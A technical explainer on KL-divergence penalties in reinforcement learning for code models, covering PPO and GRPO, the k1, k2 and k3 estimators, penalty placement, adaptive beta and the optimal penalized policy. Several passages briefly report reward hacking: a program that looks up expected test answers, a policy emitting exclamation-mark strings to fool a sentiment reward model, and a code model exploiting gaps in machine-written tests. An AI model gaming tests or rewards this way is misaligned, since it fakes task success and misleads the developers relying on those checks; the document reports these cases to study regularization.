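# KL regularization toward the reference model in reinforcement learning for code

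## Training code models against tests, and the model they start from

KL regularization keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. The training objective combines a reward for how well the model's output does at a task with a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who defined this measure of difference in 1951. For models that write programs, the reward usually comes from running each program against tests. Tests check what a program does but not how it reads, which raises the question of whether the penalty can keep a model's code close to the way people write it.

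### How developers make a code model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It generates text by sampling one of these, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Developers usually build a code model in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code, most of it written by people. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining an open-weight coding model on GitHub code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, together with proposed changes and code reviewers' comments. A pretrained model continues a file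 much as the programmers who wrote its training data would. It learns the grammar of a language as well as how programmers name things, where they split a function and when they leave a comment.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. The Qwen Team had an agent run the code in candidate answers to check them, and ranked answers with a model that scored accuracy, usefulness and conversational style.

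In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from test results instead of imitating supplied answers. It samples several programs for one problem, a computer runs each against the problem's tests, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the programs that did better than average and lowers that of the others. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Models may also write the tests. The Qwen Team had its own models write candidate tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most.

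### Two programs with the same reward

The usual reward for code is pass-or-fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the pass rate, the fraction of a problem's tests that a program passes. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

Take a small task: given a list of numbers, return the second-largest distinct value, or `None` if there isn't one. Here is one solution.

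```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    if len(distinct) < 2:
        return None
    return distinct[-2]
```

Here is another.

```python
def second_largest(x):
    return (lambda s: s[~1] if s[1:] else None)(sorted({*x}))
```

If the tests use the lists `[3, 1, 2]`, `[5, 5, 4]`, `[7]` and `[]`, both programs return 2, 4, `None` and `None`, and both earn a reward of 1. They follow the same method, but the first names its intermediate result and puts the special case on its own line, while a reader of the second has to work out that `~1` equals −2 and that `s[1:]` stands in for a length check. If the policy samples these two programs along with two that fail, the average reward is 0.5. Each passing program scores 0.5 above that average, so the algorithm reinforces them equally. A third program that only looked up the four expected answers in a table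 would also earn 1. Passing the tests without solving the task they stand for is called test gaming.

Partial credit does not help with style, because the pass rate also depends only on test results. It does not clearly help with correctness either. Li and colleagues trained three models with each kind of reward, holding the other settings fixed. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the GRPO algorithm, solved 40.6% of problems in a single attempt with the pass-or-fail reward and 40.9% with the pass rate. With sixteen attempts allowed, it solved 57.6% with the pass-or-fail reward and 55.6% with the pass rate.

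Developers can also reward qualities other than passing tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, sort the rewards in more than 50 papers by source: tools that run or analyze the code, similarity to a known solution, and learned judgments of qualities such as readability. For generating programs from written requests, they advise using test results wherever tests exist and keeping learned preferences for secondary goals, preferably counting them only once the code works. If the reward depends only on tests, both versions of `second_largest` still receive full marks.

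### The reference model and KL divergence

Such a recipe can still use the model from the previous stage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard arrangement, in which developers freeze a copy of the policy, usually the instruction-tuned model, before reinforcement learning begins. This copy is the reference model. During training, it only computes the probability of the text that the policy generates.

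KL divergence turns the comparison into a number. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over samples drawn from P, of the logarithm of the probability P gives the sample divided by the probability Q gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the penalty, P is the policy and Q is the reference model.

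A single choice of variable name shows the arithmetic. Suppose that after `def second_largest(numbers):` the model is about to name the sorted list, that only `distinct` and `s` are possible, and that each is one token. The reference model gives `distinct` a probability of 0.8 and `s` a probability of 0.2. After some reinforcement learning the policy gives each 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats}.$$

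If the policy had not moved, the divergence would be zero. If it had moved all the way to `s`, the divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61. A policy that always writes `distinct`, the clearer name, has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.223, exactly the same as the policy that had moved halfway toward `s`. KL divergence measures distance from the reference model and has no term for readability, so a policy that becomes tidier than its reference is penalized too.

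The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.193 instead of 0.223. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook that, because the samples come from the policy, the penalty falls on outputs that are likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference model. The penalty is comparatively mild when the policy stops producing something the reference model produces.

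The objective then takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where x is the prompt, y the program, r the reward, π<sub>θ</sub> the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the even split between `distinct` and `s` costs about 0.022, against a reward of 1 for passing. For a whole program the log-ratios of all its tokens add up, so many small departures can cost as much as one large one. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms most common in this work, estimate the sum from samples in different ways.

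### Code style and how to measure it

Code style covers the properties of a program that tests do not check, such as naming, structure, comments, length and idiom (the customary way to do something in a given language). Human norms are the style habits that prevail in code people write for other people to read. Public code contains plenty of careless work, and a model that learns from it learns the careless habits too. Closeness to a reference model therefore bears directly only on whether a program is typical of human code, not on whether it is good.

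Researchers have several ways to measure code quality, but none is very good. Linters are tools that scan source code for violations of set rules, such as unused variables. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, cites one count in which linters found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT. But a program can satisfy a linter without becoming better. When Kadam had models revise their code using a linter's warnings, the revised code had fewer issues than code chosen by sampling several programs and picking the best, yet a judging model rated the revised code lower for every model in the experiment.

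Complexity metrics measure properties such as the number of independent paths through a program. Both versions of `second_largest` contain a single branch, so counting paths gives them the same score. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of functions, one written by a person and one by an AI system, in which researchers learned little from complexity metrics after controlling for size. Comment density, the share of lines that are comments, is even easier to compute, but a comment that only repeats the line below it raises the figure without helping readers.

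Similarity to human code usually means overlap in tokens or structure with a human-written solution. Two clear solutions to one problem may share very little, so a low score can mean bad style or just a different approach. Scoring code by its probability under the reference model would be circular in a study of the KL penalty, since the penalty pushes that probability up.

Blinded human preference, in which programmers choose between two programs without knowing which model wrote which, comes closest to measuring what we want to know. But it is expensive, and people disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that even they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four short texts, compared with 25% by chance. Those texts were prose, so agreement on code may differ.

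Language models can stand in for the programmers at much lower cost. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, however, the models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, and in another study every model judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. Kadam advises reporting gains on measures independent of the signal that a technique uses. For the KL penalty, that means using a measure other than KL divergence, and preferably more than one.

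### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates today's code models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) began with a small neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They wanted its melodies to follow some rules of composition, but knew that the rules didn't fully describe good music. So they trained it by reinforcement learning on the rules while penalizing it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the old. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what random notes would get with 38 choices at each step.

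Jaques and colleagues also tried the method on strings of characters that encode molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the network became more likely to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and their score for resemblance to real drugs fell. The researchers attribute this partly to the pretrained network, which already gave carbon a high probability. Staying close to the frozen copy did not prevent dull outputs that were already probable under that copy.

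Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, brought the penalty into reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare texts, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on its predictions. Those predictions are reliable only for text resembling what people have compared. When the researchers used a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward and left out the penalty, the policy soon produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated adverbs, which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Training with a bonus for variety but no reference model also produced gibberish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

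In the summarization experiments, the KL penalty kept the policies writing fluent English but didn't stop them from copying, since copied sentences are also fluent. Although the penalty was on throughout, the policies trained only on human feedback copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters liked the results, perhaps because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy.

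Tests run the program, while a reward model only estimates how good it is. Lambert therefore holds that test-based rewards are much less prone to such exploitation, and reports that many recipes for reasoning models now leave out the penalty. But tests can still have gaps. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes training a code model on the fraction of tests passed, with β at 0.02, and reports that without the penalty the model repeatedly produced very short programs that exploited odd cases in machine-written tests. This result doesn't show what happened to the style of solutions that didn't exploit the tests.

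Ziegler and colleagues provide the closer precedent for style. They say they asked people to judge only the mood or vividness of a text, and relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Tests for code similarly measure correctness but not the quality of names, structure and comments. Does the KL penalty help preserve that quality too?

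## How PPO and GRPO compute and apply the KL penalty

How much the penalty can preserve depends partly on how an algorithm computes it. The KL divergence in the objective is an average over every program the policy might write. There are too many to sum over, so the algorithm must estimate the divergence from the programs it samples. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) use different estimates and apply them in different parts of the algorithm, so the same β can constrain the policy much more strongly in one than in the other.

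PPO and GRPO compute a coefficient for each sampled token and multiply it by ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>, the gradient of the token's log-probability. This gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability fastest, so a positive coefficient makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward and the KL penalty both affect the update through this coefficient. Below, R is a program's reward and r is a ratio of probabilities.

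### A training step in PPO

A step begins when the current policy samples a batch of programs. Call the policy at this moment the old policy, π<sub>old</sub>, since it stays as it is while the updates change π<sub>θ</sub>. A computer runs the tests, and each program's reward goes to its last token, because tests can only judge a complete program. The reference model then computes the probability of every token in every program. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes the standard PPO arrangement for comparison: subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward at every token. Token t of a program with T tokens therefore receives

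$$R_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the policy samples the variable name `s` with probability 0.5 and the reference model assigns it 0.1, the log-ratio is ln 5, or about 1.61. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that token is about 0.161. When the reference model assigns a token a higher probability than the policy does, the log-ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus.

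PPO also trains a value model, a second network usually about as large as the policy, which predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a program. Roughly speaking, a token's advantage A<sub>t</sub> is the reward that followed it minus what the value model expected. Since the penalty is already part of the reward, a token loses advantage if it leads into code that the reference model finds unusually improbable. The algorithm then updates the policy, often several times on the same batch, to increase

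$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

### Clipping is not the penalty

The ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> compares the policy with the one that produced the samples, not with the reference model. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only until ρ<sub>t</sub> reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that point, the clipped term is smaller, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the token's probability stops increasing the objective at 1 − ε. Clipping limits how much the algorithm updates the policy on samples that are already slightly out of date.

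Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from the old policy, but the old policy moves too, so the policy can still drift far from its starting point. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.12 on one batch before clipping stops it. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ceiling rises to 0.144. After nine batches the token can reach 0.516 without exceeding the limit on any of them. If the reference model still gives the token 0.10, the log-ratio is then 1.64, and the KL penalty is computed from that full change.

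In some runs, clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy once per batch, so π<sub>θ</sub> and π<sub>old</sub> were identical when the gradient was computed, and every ρ<sub>t</sub> was 1. The KL penalty was then the only part of the objective that involved any policy other than the current one.

### A training step in GRPO

GRPO does away with the value model. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons: a second large network costs memory and computation, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last. The policy instead samples a group of G programs for the same problem, and the group's own results serve as the yardstick. Program i gets the advantage

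$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token in the program shares it. If four programs out of eight pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing programs get +1 and the failing ones −1. If only two pass, they get +1.73 and the other six −0.58.

The penalty no longer passes through the reward. GRPO subtracts it directly in the objective, next to the clipped term:

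$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,k_3(i,t)\Big)\right].$$

Here k<sub>3</sub> estimates the divergence at one token. Practitioners call this putting the penalty in the loss. The loss is the objective with its sign reversed, and training software minimizes it. According to *DeepSeekMath*, this placement keeps the advantage simple to calculate.

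### Three estimates of the divergence

Schulman, who also led the work on PPO, compared three formulas in an informal note that much of the later literature cites. Let r be the probability the reference model gives a sampled token divided by the probability the policy gives it. Then

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The k1 estimate is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. It can be negative for a single token, although the divergence never is. The k3 estimate adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over samples from the policy, so it leaves the mean unchanged and usually reduces the noise. The k3 estimate is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1. The k2 estimate is never negative either, but its average differs slightly from the true divergence.

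In the earlier example, the policy was split evenly between `distinct` and `s`, the reference model's probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, and the true divergence was 0.223 nats. For `distinct` and `s` respectively, k1 is −0.470 and 0.916, k2 is 0.110 and 0.420, and k3 is 0.130 and 0.316. k1 and k3 both average 0.223, while k2 averages 0.265. People prefer k3 to k1 as an estimate because its two values are much closer together.

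The k3 estimator can be much noisier than k1. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve to estimate its KL divergence from a wide one, which has a true value of 1.13, and repeated this four times. The standard deviation of k1 was about 0.7 each time, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. k3 varies so much because r becomes enormous when a rare sample is far more likely under the reference distribution than under the sampling distribution.

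The next table works through single tokens. The last column is the factor that multiplies ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub> when an algorithm differentiates k3.

| Policy | Reference | r | k1 | k2 | k3 | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.21 | 19.31 | 5.22 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 | −4 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | −6.21 | 19.31 | 492.79 | −499 |

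### What each estimate does to the policy

For training, the gradient of a KL estimate matters more than its value, and that gradient depends on whether the estimate is in the reward or the loss. An estimate in the reward is a number that multiplies ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>, as the test result does, whereas the software differentiates the formula of an estimate in the loss.

For k3 the derivative takes two lines. The reference model is frozen, so r changes only through π<sub>θ</sub> in its denominator, which gives ∇r = −r ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub> and ∇(−log r) = ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>. Adding the two,

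$$\nabla k_3 = \nabla(r - 1 - \log r) = (1 - r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta.$$

The objective subtracts β times this, so a token's full coefficient in GRPO is A<sub>i</sub> − β(1 − r), as the appendix to *DeepSeekMath* also derives. If the policy gives a token more probability than the reference model does, r lies between 0 and 1, and the push against the token, β(1 − r), is always smaller than β. When the policy's probability is well above 1%, the push is almost the same whether the reference model gives the token 1% or one in a million. With k1 in the reward, the push is β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), which has no upper limit. In the table's first two rows, it rises from 1.61β to 6.21β, while the push from k3 rises only from 0.80β to 0.998β.

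*DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04. If half the programs in a group pass, each token in a passing program has an advantage of 1. When the policy already gives such a token a higher probability than the reference model does, the penalty can subtract at most 0.04 from that advantage, so it cannot stop the update from favoring the token further. The penalty can outweigh the reward only over many samples, if the token appears in failing programs about as often as in passing ones and the advantages cancel out.

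k3 is erratic when the policy has nearly stopped using a token. Suppose the policy writes `s` 99% of the time and `distinct` 1%, while the reference model writes them 20% and 80% of the time. If eight programs reach this line, there is a 92% chance that none contains `distinct`, and then the loss applies only its weak, capped push against `s`. When `distinct` appears, r is 80 and the loss pushes its probability up with a coefficient of 79β, compared with about 4.4β for k1 in the reward.

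*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the expected values of these gradients. An unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can have a biased gradient, because the policy affects both the value of the estimate on each sample and which samples are drawn. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

With k1 in the loss, nothing useful remains. Its derivative is ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>, in which the reference model does not appear at all, and which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. A developer who makes this choice adds noise to training and no regularization. With k3 in the loss, the average over samples of a single choice is

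$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two distributions swapped. It is also the gradient from training the policy to imitate the reference model's outputs.

The intended penalty is comparatively mild when the policy drops an old behavior, and it levels off at 1.61 nats if `distinct` disappears, whereas the swapped divergence grows without limit. GRPO's penalty is therefore, on average, strongest against the loss of old behaviors, such as when a policy stops using descriptive names entirely. However, much of that protection comes from the rare samples in which the old behavior still appears, so a behavior that has vanished from the samples gets little protection.

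Tang and Munos call the swapped divergence a bug and point out that the whole effect comes from the r − 1 term that k3 adds to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but also multiplies the strength of the penalty by λ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, also arrive at the swapped divergence and find it unclear whether the designers intended it.

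The difference depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. When it has moved only a little, the two divergences are close, as they were for the even split between `distinct` and `s`. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β at 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

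### The case for k2 in the loss

The k2 formula is the only one of the three that is biased as an estimate, but it has the right gradient. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives

$$\nabla k_2 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,$$

which is exactly what k1 in the reward contributes. Liu and colleagues recommend either of these two and describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to them, since 1 − r is close to −log r only when r is near 1.

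Experiments tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with β at a high 0.5 and eight answers per problem. Training with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty, as expected from the theory. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference model, with less variation in reward and answer length. On a 7-billion-parameter model, k2 again restrained the policy more, although k3 sometimes reached higher accuracy in the early and middle parts of training. The weaker penalty may explain that higher accuracy, so these runs show which formula restrains the policy more at a given β but don't establish which produces the better model.

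When PPO or GRPO updates the policy several times on one batch, the samples come from the old policy, so the KL penalty needs the same correcting ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> as the reward. A penalty in the reward is multiplied by this ratio automatically because it is part of the advantage. Liu and colleagues also found that implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually omit the ratio, as the GRPO objective above does.

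### Charging a token for what follows it

Using k2 in the loss is equivalent to using k1 in the reward when a whole program counts as a single action. Real implementations sum a separate loss for each token, and the two are then no longer equivalent.

In the compact version of `second_largest`, unusual code is almost bound to follow once the policy has written `return (lambda`. With k1 in the reward, the log-ratios of all those later tokens count against the choice of `lambda`. With a separate loss for each token, the penalty on `lambda` depends only on its own log-ratio, and each later token is penalized separately, given that `lambda` is already there. Those later tokens may be typical in that context, so their penalties may be small. For an early choice that shapes the whole program, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss may therefore matter more than which formula estimates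 the KL.

PPO and GRPO differ further because k3's gradient can only push a token's probability down with limited strength. If the code after a token diverges from the reference model by 10 nats more than the value model predicted, PPO with β = 0.04 lowers that token's advantage by 0.4. The KL term in GRPO's loss can push the token's probability down with a weight of less than 0.04, regardless of the code that follows.

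Tang and Munos show that losses for separate tokens give at best part of the gradient of the divergence for the whole sequence. In their imitation experiment, adding the missing part brought the divergence down faster. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, build a correction into GRPO. They compute the advantage from the test results as usual, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end:

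$$A_i - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}.$$

This method needs no value model and no extra passes through either network. With the larger model, it raised the share of mathematics problems solved within sixteen attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss. None of these studies examined how the answers were written, so the `lambda` example is still based only on the formula.

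### "A Comedy of Estimators"

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, and compared the resulting gradients with the gradient of the intended divergence over whole sequences. They first checked the theory on a toy model that generates binary strings, where the exact gradient can be computed, and then trained language models.

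| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Biased (zero) | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased (swapped divergence at each token) | Stable |

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The current policy always generated the samples, five per problem. With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable at some values. The researchers attribute this to the noise that a term adds even when its average is zero.

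With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every β. The third row of the earlier table suggests why. The reference model assigns that token five times the probability that the policy does, so the penalty should encourage the token. Subtracting k1, which is −1.61, does this by raising the reward. But k3 is 2.39, so subtracting it lowers the reward, which discourages the token and moves the policy further from the reference model.

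Only k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave more accurate models both within and outside the training domain. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6.21% on mathematics, the training domain, and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 15.94% within the domain and 3.65% outside it, so these results don't establish that an unbiased penalty preserves general knowledge better.

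Shah and colleagues also tested each estimate in both the reward and the loss at once, which makes the gradient unbiased for k3 as well as for k1. Every unbiased combination gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss alone. The swapped divergence stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from its gradient, while k1 in the reward left the policy's outputs less varied. The researchers say that neither observation explains the difference in accuracy.

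Even with the better estimator, accuracy fell as β rose for both stable placements of the penalty. The experiment closest to programming trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 15,000 CodeIO problems, and the run without a penalty did better than those with β fixed at 0.1. In these problems, the model is given a piece of code and must predict the output for a given input, or the input for a given output. The model doesn't write any code, so the experiment can't show how the penalty affects coding style. It also tested only one nonzero β, so it doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would have hurt performance less.

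The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training. Large projects often let some machines generate answers while others update the policy, which saves time but means that the samples come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β at only 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the samples may lag behind). Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a level of 10, where k1 in the reward again produced the more accurate model. The theory explains these results less well, because none of the four gradients is unbiased when the samples are stale. Still, the results give developers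 a reason to keep a small penalty for stability, regardless of its effect on the quality of the text.

### Fixed and adaptive β

All these runs kept β constant. A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model, and the resulting divergence depends on where reward and penalty balance. A developer who wants to control the divergence itself can adapt β during training to reach a target.

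Ziegler and colleagues used such a rule in some of their experiments with human feedback. After each batch, they computed the relative error, the measured divergence minus the target, divided by the target. They limited this error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, then multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the limited error. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 15, the error of 0.5 is reduced to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed at 15 nats, β would double in about 35 batches.

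The KL target sets how much the policy should diverge from the reference model, but not in what way. A divergence of ten nats could come from a new algorithm or from worse variable names. Because the divergence adds up over tokens, a target that suits 50-token solutions becomes strict for 500-token ones. Liu and colleagues warn that β should change outside the gradient calculation and separately from any rescaling of the advantages.

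### Why GRPO's real β varies from problem to problem

GRPO does rescale its advantages, because it divides them by the group's standard deviation. It does not divide the penalty. To see the effect, multiply a token's whole coefficient by the standard deviation σ:

$$\sigma\left[\frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta(1-r)\right] = (R_i - \mu) - \beta\sigma(1-r),$$

where μ is the group's mean reward. Relative to the plain reward, the penalty acts with a coefficient of βσ. Vojnovic and Yun obtain the same factor in their analysis of large groups.

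For a pass-or-fail reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives σ as √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of programs that pass in a group of G. σ peaks at 0.5 when half the group passes, so a β of 0.04 has an effective coefficient of at most 0.02. The effective coefficient falls to 0.013 with one pass in eight, where σ is 0.33, and to 0.005 with one pass in 64. The penalty is weakest relative to the reward on problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

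Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, do not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one response passes, skipping this division shrinks the advantage by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. The penalty stays the same size, so the same β restrains the policy more. Comparing β across recipes therefore means little without knowing whether each one divides by the standard deviation.

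If every program in a group passes, or every one fails, the advantages are all zero, and the KL penalty is the only term in the loss that updates the policy for that problem. When a problem is easy enough that every program passes, GRPO therefore only pulls the policy back toward the reference model's way of writing code.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also complicates the advice to put k1 in the reward. Yao and colleagues prove that subtracting the penalty before GRPO normalizes the rewards changes the objective, because the penalty alters the group's mean and standard deviation. Subtracting it there also reduces all the token-level information to one number per program. They report that training collapsed with this setup. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem because their main runs subtracted a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation and their Countdown runs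 used Dr. GRPO.

When all eight programs in a group pass, their rewards after the penalty are 1 − βK<sub>i</sub>, where K<sub>i</sub> is the sum of program i's log-ratios. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Each advantage becomes (mean(K) − K<sub>i</sub>)/std(K), which is the same whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. A penalty that the developer meant to be negligible therefore produces advantages as large as a strong penalty would, and the program with the lowest total log-ratio gets the highest one.

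## What the penalty preserves when the only reward is passing the tests

The estimator and its placement shape each update. It is easier to work out where the updates should eventually lead, because the penalized objective has a single best policy with an exact formula. The formula shows which habits of the reference model survive a pass-or-fail reward. The derivation treats a whole program as one choice and assumes the policy can be any distribution over programs, though no real network is quite that flexible.

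### The best policy under the penalty

Written out as sums for a single prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now build a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each program by exp(R/β), then dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

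Taking logarithms gives log π<sub>ref</sub>(y) = log π\*(y) − R(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof of an already standard result, then works out what it means for pass-or-fail rewards.

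When the only reward is passing the tests, every passing program gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every failing program gets a factor of 1. The odds of passing (the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing) therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Passing programs keep their ratio

Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another removes Z:

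$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If both programs pass, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model writes the clear version of `second_largest` nine times as often as the `lambda` version, so does the optimal policy, whether β is 1 or 0.0001. The penalty can preserve a preference for descriptive names or conventional structure, but it cannot strengthen one. It would equally preserve a preference for the `lambda` version.

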